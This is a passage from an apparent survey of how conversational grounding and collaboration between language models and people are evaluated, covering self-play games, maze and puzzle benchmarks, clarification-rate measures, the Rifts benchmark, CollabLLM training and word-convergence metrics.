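In the chess task, the later position can usually be identified by counting the pieces, because captures reduce their number. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro used this method. With reasoning and eight turns, it was right 91.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On COVR, its score with reasoning fell from 61.5 per cent with two turns to 58.8 with 16, while its score without reasoning rose from 53.2 to 59.3. Private reasoning and conversation may therefore partly substitute for each other.

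In MD3 and Tangram, the models stopped too soon. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average in MD3, although the prompt told players not to answer until they were sure. Since each turn was short, the players exchanged less information in total than they did with two turns.

Success in the name-game rises with more turns mostly because of luck, even though each player has private information. Suppose each list has 16 people and the players take turns naming someone, without repeating themselves. With two turns, each can try one name, and their chance of finding the shared person is 1 − (15/16)², or 12 per cent. With 16 turns, each can try eight names, and the chance is 1 − (8/16)², or 75 per cent. At 16 turns, a program that Eisenstein and colleagues built to guess this way beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. In one winning game, a player happened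 to mention an Isabella who worked at Tesla and liked Miles Davis. The other player selected a matching Isabella without checking the allergy, which also had to match.

In an earlier study, people who played a spoken version of MD3 found the right photograph 86 to 91 per cent of the time, more often than any of the models. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed. People had to rule out 12 wrong photographs, compared with five or six for the models, but they never had to decide whether the right one was missing. They had no word limit, but were trying to solve as many examples as possible in five minutes. A human pair used about 60 words per photograph. In almost every setting, each model used fewer than 50 of its 128 tokens, so the models had enough left to ask much more.

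Newer Gemini Flash models showed similar trends. In a further test where extra turns also brought extra tokens, Gemini 3.5 Flash got better at chess with more turns but did not consistently improve at MD3, Tangram or COVR. These newer tests covered only Flash models, so they do not show how a newer Pro model would do.

Eisenstein and colleagues then searched the conversations for a cause. When Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted an answer its partner had proposed early in a chess game, that answer was right 95 per cent of the time, which is better than the model's overall score, so agreeing too readily did not seem to be the cause. The models' messages also had enough content, with a higher proportion of informative words than people's messages. Coherence did not provide a clear explanation either, because private reasoning made the conversations less coherent while improving some of the scores.

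### PARLEY

Hernandez and Wilson (2026) designed four puzzles in *PARLEY* to find out how collaboration fails. Two copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played each puzzle 100 times, with up to 30 turns per conversation. The researchers later repeated the test with extra instructions, running each puzzle 50 times.

| Puzzle | What each agent sees or does | Success | With extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
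| Tangrams | One sees a row of four symbols; the other has to reproduce it | 34% | 46% |
| Map | One sees the map; the other moves | 55% | 68% |
| Grid | Both see the grid; one places X's and the other O's | 73% | 80% |
| Scenes | Each sees a picture with two different objects missing; they must find all four | 80% | 88% |
| All | | 60.5% | 70.5% |

To classify the failures, Hernandez and Wilson had GPT-4o list every error in all 400 conversations, including the successful ones. It described each of the 1,621 errors in general terms, such as "The agents repeated a failed approach without variation", so that the puzzle's vocabulary would not determine the groups. Another model turned each description into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning. A clustering program grouped similar descriptions into three categories and divided each category in two. GPT-4o proposed names for the groups,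 and the researchers revised them.

They chose this structure in advance, so the data do not show that there are exactly six kinds of failure. Despite their general wording, the groups also largely correspond to individual puzzles. Grid produced 97 per cent of the picture-reading errors, and Map produced 82 per cent of the spatial errors.

The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each type of error was associated with failure, controlling for the puzzle and the other types of error. A coefficient of 0.34 means that conversations with that type of error were about 34 percentage points more likely to fail.

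| Type of error | Share of all errors | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a picture | 5.6% | 0.02 |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% | 0.26 |
| Losing track of what they had tried | 15.1% | 0.16 |
| Not using feedback | 21.2% | 0.34 |
| Not verifying progress | 34.7% | 0.16 |
| Vague or redundant communication | 17.4% | 0.24 |

All the associations were statistically significant except the one for misreading a picture. Failure to use feedback was the strongest predictor, occurring in 78.5 per cent of failed conversations and 21.5 per cent of successful ones. In one Tangrams game, an agent learned that two symbols in its sequence were wrong, tried another sequence, and then submitted the rejected one again. But the design of the games probably explains part of this association, because each wrong attempt gives a pair another rejection it could ignore, and a pair that succeeds at the first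 attempt receives none.

Verification errors were more common in successful conversations (89.3 per cent) than in failed ones (70.3 per cent), although their coefficient links them to failure. This may be because the two easiest puzzles, Grid and Scenes, produced most of these errors. An evaluator who only counted errors across all the puzzles could conclude that failing to verify progress helps.

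The extra instructions told both agents to question their assumptions, express uncertainty, test one hypothesis at a time, use all feedback, change a strategy that had failed twice, and describe things precisely. The overall improvement of 10 points was statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the improvements on individual puzzles were not. Hernandez and Wilson present the result as support for their classification, but they added all six instructions at once and did not compare them with general advice to be careful, so the classification may have contributed little to the gain.

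### Comparing pairs with a model working alone

Making lucky success rare does not remove the other reasons for failure. The earlier equation for the success rate assumed that partners who understand each other always succeed. If they succeed only with probability *p*, then

*s* = *up* + (1 − *u*)*g*

where *u* is still the share of conversations in which they understand each other. Even when *g* is zero, a success rate of 60 per cent could mean that they always understood each other but often misread the pictures (*u* = 1, *p* = 0.6), or that they understood each other only 60 per cent of the time and then never made a mistake (*u* = 0.6, *p* = 1). To separate these cases, an evaluator can give one model everything that both partners know and see how often it succeeds alone.

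Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, did this with mazes. They hid about half the squares on each of two copies of a maze, so that the copies together showed the whole. A model first solved the complete maze alone, then solved it alone from the two partial copies. Finally, two copies of the model each received one partial maze and had to agree on every move. The total loss therefore has two parts:

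complete − pair = (complete − two halves) + (two halves − pair)

The first part is the loss in performance from combining split information, and the second is the loss from doing so with a partner. The researchers score each attempt as (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is the shortest distance from start to goal and *b* is the distance left at the end. A pair that starts 8 steps away and stops 2 steps short scores 0.75.

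About a third of the 32 models tested did significantly worse when they had to combine two partial mazes alone, and nearly all did even worse with a partner. Two copies of OpenAI's o3 still averaged 0.88, but two copies of GPT-4.1-mini averaged only 0.39, although GPT-4.1-mini could solve such mazes alone. The scores of the strongest model, GPT-5, barely dropped. Its few recorded failures on the standard mazes occurred because the grading program misinterpreted its coordinates.

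The second part of the loss probably isn't all due to misunderstanding. A model working alone could review its whole route before submitting it, while a pair's move took effect as soon as both agreed, and one step into a wall ended the game. Models in both settings were also told to hurry because the game was timed, but haste may do more harm to a pair that first has to agree on how to describe the maze.

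*CooperBench* shows a similar gap in programming. Two agents add different features to the same software, and the features may conflict unless the agents coordinate. Across 600 tasks, the pairs' success rate was on average 30 per cent lower than when agents worked alone.

In the telecom tasks of *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the agent helps a simulated customer whose phone is not working. The agent can change settings on the customer's account, but only the customer can restart the phone or turn off airplane mode. In the comparison test, the agent receives a written summary of the problem and controls the phone itself. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 34 per cent of tasks with the customer, 18 percentage points less than when it worked alone. o4-mini succeeded in 42 per cent with the customer, 25 points less than alone. Both models therefore kept a little under two thirds of their solo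 success rate, so o4-mini's larger drop does not mean that it was proportionally worse at working with the customer.

Part of the drop may come from the simulated customer. Barres and colleagues found that it made an error serious enough to prevent success in 3 of 50 conversations. In a separate test, they gave the agent the correct sequence of steps but left the customer in control of the phone. This also improved the results, so working out the solution was part of the difficulty.

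Newer models have almost eliminated this gap. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists success rates of 99.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 98.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 on telecom tasks done with the customer, so working alone could raise either score by at most about 1 point. But Barres and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not fully represent the difference in knowledge between an expert and a novice. A good human adviser would have to work out what a confused customer thinks is wrong and adapt the explanation.

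### From self-play to people

As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, models in self-play do not have to imitate human laziness or vagueness as simulated users do, so a poor imitation cannot distort the result. But two copies of a model may share habits that a person lacks. In the maze study, the odds of a disagreement were 40 per cent lower between copies of one model than between different models.

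Changing the partner can also change the result in ways that are hard to predict. In tests by Davidson and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 did better with some other models than with a copy of itself. When o3 was paired with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair averaged 0.77 if o3 wrote first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. In its opening message, o3 typically described its part of the maze, explained how it was numbering the squares and asked for the missing ones. When GPT-4.1-mini opened by suggesting a move, o3 often did the same instead of trying to establish the whole map. People usually write first when they use an AI system, so a self-play score may not show how well the system responds to a vague opening.

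A more direct test would have people play these games with the models, as in the puzzle benchmark by Poelitz and colleagues. The evaluator could then compare human pairs, model pairs and mixed pairs on the same examples. Final scores alone would not be enough for this comparison, since the models in PhotoBook earned some of their points by copying each other's answers.

### Finding the misunderstanding

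Sometimes only the transcript shows how a conversation went wrong. In one maze game, two copies of Grok 3, A and B, started at (1, 1) and had to reach (5, 5). A wrote coordinates as (row, column), while B wrote them as (column, row). The start and the goal look the same either way, so neither noticed the difference.

A suggested moving right to (1, 2), which was clear on its map. B replied that (1, 2) was a wall, but B was describing the square below the start. B suggested moving down instead, relying on A's statement that the square below was clear. That statement was also wrong, because the square was hidden on A's map. A accepted that (1, 2) must be a wall "even though it appears as a path on mine", and they agreed to move down into the actual wall.

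The final position shows only that A and B failed. They agreed on the move, so even the rule of an agreement game would not have stopped them. But the transcript shows that A had noticed a contradiction between the two maps, which were supposed to show the same maze. A could have asked B which number was the row, but instead it apologised for suggesting the right move.

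## Counting clarifications, confirmations and repairs

A reader of one transcript can notice a missing question, like the one about coordinates in the maze game. To look for such gaps in thousands of transcripts, researchers label each utterance by its role in grounding and count the labels.

### Traum's grounding acts

Many of these labels come from a scheme by David Traum. Clark and Brennan divide a contribution into presentation and acceptance, but participants often can't tell which phase they are in. Suppose someone planning a rail shipment says, "Move the boxcar to Corning." The presentation was complete if the listener replies "ok", but not if the speaker goes on, "and load it with oranges". Traum points out in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* that a program taking part in the conversation has to decide what to do before it knows which will happen. He therefore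 labels each utterance by its effect on a unit of content that the two parties are trying to add to their common ground.

| Grounding act | What it does |
|---|---|
| Initiate | Starts a new unit |
| Continue | Adds related content from the same speaker |
| Acknowledge | Shows or claims understanding of what the other person said |
| Repair | Corrects a misunderstanding, or a possible one |
| Request repair | Signals a lack of understanding |
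| Request acknowledgement | Prompts the other person to acknowledge |
| Cancel | Abandons the unit without grounding it |

The scheme also tracks what each unit still needs. When Mara says, "Hang the landscape by the door," she initiates a unit that needs an acknowledgement from Jonas. He requests a repair by asking, "The one with the river?", so the unit now needs a repair from her and then an acknowledgement from him. Mara makes the repair with "No, the barn," and Jonas completes the unit by acknowledging it with "Right, barn by the door." If Jonas had silently hung a picture, a transcript of their words would contain only the initiation.

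Some utterances are hard to label. Jonas's question shows that he understood "by the door", but Traum's scheme gives the whole unit a single state. Repetitions are even harder to label, because a listener who repeats "the barn" may be acknowledging it, correcting something or checking whether he heard correctly. Traum suggests that such a check may work as an acknowledgement if he heard correctly and as a request for repair if he didn't.

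Two questions that both check a guess can be counted under different labels. *Conversational Grounding in LLMs*, a 2026 conference poster by Elizabeth, Lecorvé and colleagues, includes a sample dialogue in which someone looking for a friend asks, "Is it the bakery next to the supermarket?" The guess is wrong, and the question is labelled "request repair". The same person then asks, "Next to the mall?" This guess is right, and the question is labelled "request acknowledgement".

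### From labels to measures

Evaluators usually turn the labels into one of three measures:

- The rate of an act is the share of a party's turns that contain it.
- The unanswered share is the number of repair requests that receive no repair, divided by all repair requests.
- A party's share of the repair work is its repairs and clarifying questions, divided by those of both parties.

Suppose a user and a chatbot take ten turns each. The user corrects the chatbot three times and twice asks what it meant, but the chatbot answers only one of those questions. The chatbot asks one clarifying question, which the user answers. The user's clarification rate is 20 per cent and the chatbot's is 10 per cent. One of the three clarification requests goes unanswered. Counting both corrections and clarification requests as repairs, the user starts five of the six.

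An evaluator should compare rates of grounding responses only between similar conversations. Traum reports that 93 per cent of substantive turns in one set of spoken planning dialogues received a grounding response. When people solved a mystery through typed messages and a shared whiteboard, only 41 per cent of their communications did. The whiteboard kept information in view, so they had less need to confirm it.

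### Models and people in the same conversations

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compares a model with people in the same conversations. The study used 100 online conversations from each of three settings: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 wrote its own version based on the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then labelled both versions for clarifying questions, acknowledgements and follow-up questions, which ask for more about something the speaker has already understood.

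The table gives the percentage of messages with each label, for people first and then for GPT-3.5.

| Setting | Follow-up | Acknowledgement | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.9 / 1.1 | 3.1 / 0 |
| English lessons | 12.0 / 11.6 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 3.8 / 0.6 |
| Charity appeals | 8.2 / 1.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0 |

On average, the models' messages were 77.5 per cent less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. But the researchers counted an acknowledgement only if the message contained nothing else. One GPT-3.5 message included "I can understand why that would make you feel down," followed by advice, so it would not count as an acknowledgement. Some of the gap in acknowledgements may therefore arise because the model writes one long message where a person would send several short ones.

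Frequency also doesn't show whether a question came at the right moment, so the researchers used κ to test whether the model and the person performed the same acts at the same points. The average was about 0.11 for follow-ups and for acknowledgements, and close to 0 for clarifications. Between people, the average was about 0.38 on the emotional-support conversations. Even people often disagreed about when to ask, so a model that asks at a different point from one particular supporter has not necessarily made a mistake.

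Shaikh and colleagues then looked for a cause in model training. They first trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on example conversations, but this had no clear effect on how well it agreed with people about when to use each act. They then gave it preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies to produce the kind marked as better. Agreement fell as this training continued, with correlations from −0.70 to −0.89. A likely explanation is that only 13.8 per cent of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones.

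Preference training had a less consistent effect on how often the models used these acts. It lowered the average rate in a separate group of Llama models. In the Mistral comparison, follow-ups fell from 20 to 16 per cent of messages, but acknowledgements rose from 12 to 19 per cent. The evidence that preference training worsened the timing of grounding acts is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced their number. All these models date from 2023 or earlier.

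### Who does the repair work?

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, compared WildChat and Bing Chat logs of people talking to chatbots built on OpenAI's models with MultiWOZ, where a person played the assistant. Users corrected the chatbots in 18 per cent of their turns, but corrected the human assistants in only 3 per cent. Chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, compared with 5 per cent for human assistants.

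The paper's best-known result is that the models were three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification. The humans in this comparison were the chatbots' own users, who asked in 6 per cent of their turns, while the chatbots asked in 2 per cent. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked in only 2 per cent of turns, so by this count the chatbots asked as often as people in the same role. However, booking a hotel, as in MultiWOZ, is simpler than many of the tasks people bring to a chatbot, and the users' frequent corrections suggest that the chatbots needed to ask more often.

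How a study defines an act can reverse its result. In the 2023 study, GPT-3.5 acknowledged too little. The 2025 study also counted acknowledgements within longer messages, such as "I can help you write a story," and found that chatbots acknowledged too much. Elizabeth and colleagues list the use of different sets of acts as one of the main weaknesses of this kind of evaluation.

Trouble also tended to continue once it began. In WildChat, a user's first labelled turn had a 12 per cent chance of correcting, rewording or restarting a request. After a turn that did so, the chance that the next would also do one of these was 30 per cent. In Bing Chat, the chance rose from 8 to 32 per cent. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that early failures compound. But some of the pattern may come from differences between conversations, since a difficult request can cause trouble at every turn even if no failure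 makes the next one more likely.

### The Rifts benchmark

To test models directly, the researchers selected 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. They first trained a forecaster, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict from a user's message which grounding act the user would perform next, without seeing the chatbot's reply. This is difficult, and the forecaster scored 0.61 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The researchers kept messages for which it predicted correctly, favouring those where it was most confident.

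In the resulting benchmark, Rifts, the correct response depends on the forecast. If the user is likely to build on the reply, the model should ask a follow-up question. If the user is likely to have to correct or clarify something, as with the message "I need to remove a heart", the model should ask for clarification. If no further grounding is likely to be needed, the model should simply answer.

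Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23 per cent. They answered directly in 96 per cent of the cases where they should have, but asked the expected kind of question in only 2 per cent of the others. Of the 578 messages in the test set, 139 require no question, so a system that never asked one would score 24 per cent.

The researchers then used a forecaster to decide when to tell Llama-3.1-8B to ask a question, and its score rose to 54 per cent. But they had used the same kind of forecaster to choose the test messages, so some of this improvement comes from how the test was made. Some of the expected questions may also be unnecessary. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" is supposed to prompt a clarifying question, but a list of common causes might serve the user well.

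Rifts stops after the model's first reply. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) continues the conversation to test whether users can rely on repair. The researchers gave models unsolvable questions and then objected to their answers. In one example, a model points out the problem in the question but still gives a wrong answer, which it corrects only after the user objects. The researchers also made misleading objections, because a model that abandons a correct answer appears to be making a repair. They found that each model was unreliable in its own way once a conversation went beyond a single turn.

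### Unanswered requests in Ubuntu help chats

A repair request is useful to an evaluator because it marks a point where a participant noticed a problem. In *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025) investigated whether answering such requests is associated with success. They used 200 typed conversations in which one person helped another with the Ubuntu operating system.

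Three computer science students marked each stretch of "friction" in the conversations, meaning a disruption caused by a mismatch in what the two people took to be common ground. In one conversation, a helper suggested that someone "try" a command. The other person typed "try" as part of the command and got an error message, so the helper repeated the command without that word. The students also graded each conversation's success from 1 (no progress) to 3 (problem solved).

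Friction was only slightly less common in successful conversations. It occurred in 30 of the 52 conversations that made no progress (58 per cent), 49 of the 89 that made some (55 per cent), and 30 of the 59 that solved the problem (51 per cent). With so few conversations, these differences could easily be due to chance. The percentages are from the paper's table and differ somewhat from those in its text. Conversations with friction were longer, averaging 49 turns compared with 29 for those without.

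Two of the researchers then examined 152 cases of friction in 70 conversations, using two of Traum's labels, repair and request repair.

| Outcome | Conversations | Repair requests | Unanswered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | 21 | 36 | 11 (30.6%) |
| Some progress or solved | 49 | 75 | 17 (22.7%) |

As expected, more requests went unanswered in conversations where people made no progress. However, the difference would have disappeared if three more of the 36 requests in those conversations had received an answer. It is also unclear whether the unanswered requests caused the lack of progress, because a helper who doesn't know how to fix the computer may stop replying, leaving both the request and the original problem unresolved.

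The share of unanswered requests is still easier to interpret than a simple count of repairs. A high count can mean that a pair had many misunderstandings or that they dealt with them well, while an unanswered request is a failure in either case. But the measure misses misunderstandings that neither partner noticed, such as the one caused by the two Groks writing coordinates differently.

### How reliably can language models label these acts?

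Most of these studies use a language model for labelling because people would take too long. Researchers check the model's labels against those of human annotators with F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that is high only if the model finds most of the true cases and most of the cases it finds are true.

In the 2023 study, GPT-4 averaged an F1 of 0.89 across the three collections of conversations when its prompt included examples. Without examples it did much worse, and its F1 for clarifying questions fell from 0.85 to 0.40, partly because it confused them with follow-ups. In the Rifts study, GPT-4o-mini averaged an F1 of 0.75 across seven labels. Its F1 for clarification was 0.67, but this figure is very uncertain because the test set contained only seven clarifications. The human annotators also found clarifications and follow-ups hard to tell apart at first.

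Small labelling errors can greatly distort the count of a rare act. Suppose a system asks for clarification in 2 per cent of its turns, and a labeller finds 80 per cent of these questions but also mislabels 2 per cent of the other turns as clarifications. The labeller will report a rate of about 3.6 per cent, and more than half of the turns it counts will be mistakes. If it makes more mistakes on a model's long replies than on a user's short ones, it will also distort the comparison between them.

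Labelling an explicit question is easier than finding a misunderstanding. Sarkar and colleagues had GPT-4o look for friction in the Ubuntu chats and counted a match if the model marked any part of a stretch the students had marked. Its F1 was 0.34, while pairs of students scored between 0.44 and 0.66 against each other. Although it marked 495 cases and the students only 238, it missed many of theirs. The cases it missed tended to come later in the conversation and were less likely to include an explicit request for repair. By contrast, its ratings of conversation success had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the students' ratings.

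In one case that GPT-4o missed, a helper recommended a program called nmap, and the other person asked, "how about nmap?" The helper took this as a suggestion and replied, "yeah, i said nmap." The other person then had to explain that they were asking how to use it. An evaluator who searches only for phrases such as "what do you mean?" would also miss this case.

### A puzzle with a hidden board

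Newer labellers may do better, but even with perfect labels, it would still be unclear what a change in the count means. The puzzle benchmark by Poelitz and colleagues shows why. One partner, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, has to recreate it from the Helper's typed instructions, choosing from 24 pieces, many of them similar. After a practice round, each pair solves four puzzles in which the same pieces recur in different arrangements, so pairs can learn from experience.

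The researchers paired each of 40 people with GPT-4.1. Half of the people were Helpers and half were Workers. Within each role, half had a shared view, in which the Helper received a picture of the Worker's board with each message the Worker sent. In the other pairs, the Helper could not see the board and had to rely on the Worker's words alone.

In earlier experiments with a similar puzzle, human pairs who lost the shared view gave more detailed descriptions and asked for more confirmation and clarification. Poelitz and colleagues expected the same here. They had GPT-5.2 label each message as a presentation, clarification, repair or acceptance, and found the opposite:

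| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | More with the shared view (p < 0.001) |
| Change in success over the four puzzles | No significant change with either view |
| Total words | No significant difference between views (p = 0.65) |
| Clarifications by GPT-4.1 as Worker | Fewer with the hidden board (p < 0.01) |
| Repairs by human Helpers | Fewer with the hidden board (p < 0.001) |

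The pairs with the hidden board made more errors but did less to find and correct them. Their messages mostly accepted what the partner had said. In one conversation, GPT-4.1, as the Helper, gave an instruction and the person asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it could not see the board and moved on to the next piece instead of asking the person to describe the board.

The people in the study may have asked less because asking did not help much. Poelitz and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment in which people were less willing to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI. Users' low repair rate may therefore reflect low expectations as well as a lack of problems.

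With the shared view, both human and GPT-4.1 Workers made fewer clarifications over the four puzzles. Success did not improve, however, and Helpers continued to make many repairs, so the drop may not be a sign of growing understanding. Poelitz and colleagues suggest that Helpers were relying on the picture to catch mistakes. In one conversation, a person told GPT-4.1 to rotate a cream-coloured piece by 90 degrees, then had to give the same correction in the next puzzle.

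The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, so it could have missed a modest improvement over the course of the four puzzles. Poelitz and colleagues also stress that their results with GPT-4.1 may not hold for other models, prompts or interfaces.

### Why a falling count is ambiguous

The two possible causes of a falling count can be separated with a simple equation. Let *n* be the share of turns at which a clarifying question is needed, *a* the chance that the system asks when it is needed, and *w* the chance that it asks when it is not. The clarification rate is

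*c* = *na* + (1 − *n*)*w*

A clarification rate can fall because the pair understand each other better or because the system asks fewer of the questions it needs to ask. Suppose a system never asks needless questions, so *w* is 0. If half of its turns need a question and it asks one in 80 per cent of those turns, its clarification rate is 40 per cent. If better understanding reduces the share of turns that need a question to a quarter, and the system still asks in 80 per cent of them, the rate falls to 20 per cent. The rate also falls to 20 per cent if half of the turns still need a question but the system asks in only 40 per cent of them.

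An evaluator who knows only *c* cannot tell these cases apart. In the puzzle study, the success rate helps distinguish them. Pairs with the hidden board made more mistakes, so they probably needed more clarification, yet they asked for less, which suggests that they neglected to ask for clarification they needed.

A more direct solution is to control whether a question is needed. *Pardon?* (2026) does this for models that listen to speech. Some of its spoken inputs contain enough information to answer and others do not, and a model scores well only if it answers the first kind and starts a repair on the second. Rifts uses the same principle, but relies on forecasts of users' behaviour to decide when a question is needed.

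### The cost of asking too much

A system can easily raise its count by asking more questions, whether or not they help. In the 2023 study, Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask follow-up and clarifying questions and to show empathy. In the emotional-support conversations, follow-ups rose from 11 to 42 per cent of messages, compared with a human rate of 28 per cent. Their timing also matched the human supporters' more closely, with κ rising from 0.12 to 0.26. Clarifications rose from 0 to about 1 per cent of messages, but their timing matched the human supporters' slightly less well than chance.

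Traum proposed a formula for deciding whether a grounding act is worthwhile:

utility = importance × (grounding after the act − grounding before it) / cost

By this formula, a question that confirms a hotel booking may be worth asking once but not twice, because the user's first answer already grounds the content well. The time and effort of both parties count against asking, as do any further repairs if the question causes confusion. Shaikh and colleagues add the risk to privacy, since a system that asks many questions may lead people to reveal sensitive information.

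Questions may also give users too much confidence. *Is That Clear?* (2026) points out that grounding establishes that the parties understand each other, not that what follows is correct. A user who has answered several sensible questions may feel the system understands the request and so check its final answer less carefully.

### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, tested whether training a model for the whole conversation would produce better results than training it to give the best immediate reply. They started with Llama-3.1-8B. During training, a simulated user continued the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply, and the reply earned a reward based on how the conversation turned out:

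reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The formula counts the tokens that the user has to read and write, and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. A language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. A question can receive a high reward if it leads to a better result, but a needless one adds to the token penalty.

In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model immediately writes code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never asked for. CollabLLM first asks about the user's preferences. A reward for immediate helpfulness scores the code higher because it looks more complete, while a reward that accounts for the next two or three turns scores the question much higher.

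The researchers tested the models with a simulated user on three tasks. The table compares the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and the version of CollabLLM trained further on new simulated conversations.

| Measure | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document editing, BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
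| Mathematics answers correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Tokens per mathematics conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

CollabLLM did best on every measure, though its gains over the prompted model were only 2 to 4 percentage points in coding and mathematics. Its interactivity scores were also much higher, but this is weaker evidence because its training rewarded interactivity directly.

In a further test, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three models. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time spent by 10.4 per cent. People took longest with the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions, but the CollabLLM result shows that a model can ask questions without wasting its users' time. Participants rated their own documents, so the study does not show whether an independent reader would have preferred those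 written with CollabLLM.

Wu and colleagues also gave the models questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear, so the results provide estimates of *a* and *w*.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous (*a*) | Asked when it was clear (*w*) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% |

CollabLLM was much more likely than GPT-4o to ask for clarification, both when a question was ambiguous and when it was clear. If failing to ask and asking needlessly are equally bad, CollabLLM does better only when more than about 38 per cent of questions are ambiguous. If failing to ask is four times as bad, the threshold falls to about 13 per cent. The better model therefore depends on how often users are unclear and how serious a misunderstanding would be for them.

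These experiments support training models for the outcome of a conversation, but they do not show that grounding acts caused the improvement. The training could have changed much else about the replies, and the researchers did not report how many clarifications or repairs each model made. A simple count of clarifying questions would also include unhelpful ones in CollabLLM's favor. One participant complained that it asked for information they had already provided.

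## Convergence of wording and falling effort

People who mention the same thing repeatedly tend to settle on a name for it and use fewer words each time. If a short name still picks out the right thing, both partners probably understand it the same way. An evaluator can compare the wording of almost any turn with earlier turns, whereas a count of clarifying questions is informative only if someone asks one.

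### Why people's descriptions get shorter

In 1986, Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs seated pairs of people with a screen between them and gave each person the same set of tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple shapes. One person, the director, described the figures so that the other, the matcher, could put them in the same order. Each pair did this six times. The early descriptions were long because the figures had no ordinary names. A director might first call a figure "a person skating with one leg stuck out behind" and by the end call it "the skater".

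Brennan and Clark (1996) explained this by conceptual pacts, which are temporary agreements between partners about how to see something. A pair who call a figure "the skater" have agreed to see it as a skater, though another pair might see a bird. According to *A Multimodal Framework for Aligning Human Linguistic Descriptions with Visual Perceptual Data* (2026), a partner who abandons the agreed name can slow the listener down or cause confusion and mistakes. It is less clear how closely listeners tie a name to one partner. In a 2002 experiment by Barr and Keysar, listeners were no slower when a new speaker used names that the listeners had established with someone else.

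Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed a simpler mechanism in their 2004 interactive-alignment model. It relies on priming, the tendency to reuse a word or sentence structure after hearing it. According to the summary in *Predicting Success in Dialogue* (Reitter and Moore, 2007), repetition at one level encourages repetition at others. For example, a speaker who repeats a verb is more likely to repeat the sentence structure around it. These effects lead the partners towards the same picture of the situation without either having to keep a separate record of what the other knows.

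### The word novelty rate

To measure whether wording is settling down, an evaluator has to treat dropping a word differently from changing one. Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, do this with the word novelty rate:

word novelty rate = (insertions + substitutions) / (words in the previous description)

The rate counts the new words needed to turn the previous description of an object into the current one. Deletions do not count, because people naturally drop words as they repeat a description. Hua and Artzi also ignore most function words, such as "the" and "a", but keep prepositions.

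Suppose a player describes a puzzle piece as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", which has five words, not counting articles. If the next description is "the pink checkerboard", the player has deleted three words and added none, so the rate is 0/5, or 0. If it is "the rosy chessboard", the player has also substituted two words, so the rate is 2/5, or 0.4. The new descriptions are equally short, but with the second, the partner has to work out whether "chessboard" means the same piece.

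Other researchers measure how much the wording of two descriptions overlaps. One measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that the two descriptions share divided by the number of distinct words that occur in either. Another is the proportion of content words in the new description that the speaker has reused from the old one.

| Next description | Word novelty rate | Jaccard similarity | Share reused |
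|---|---|---|---|
| "The pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" (again) | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| "The pink checkerboard" | 0 | 0.43 | 100% |
| "The rosy chessboard" | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0% |

The word novelty rate and the share of words reused do not distinguish exact repetition from useful shortening, while Jaccard similarity scores exact repetition higher. An evaluator therefore also needs to know how long the descriptions are and whether the partner understood them.

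### An early test of models

Hua and Artzi tested five models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, using 54 games that people had already played. In each game, a speaker describes four similar photographs six times each. When the models played the speaker with only the basic rules, none became more efficient. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on. Gemini's novelty rate, the share of words in a description that are new, still fell because it added about the same number of new words each time while its descriptions grew longer.

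Two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVa, had very low novelty rates because they tended to repeat their first description of each photograph. Hua and Artzi gave both models the real transcripts and altered versions in which the speaker never changed a description. Both models assigned a higher probability to the repetitive version in all 54 games. A language model can therefore repeat itself simply because repetition makes text more predictable.

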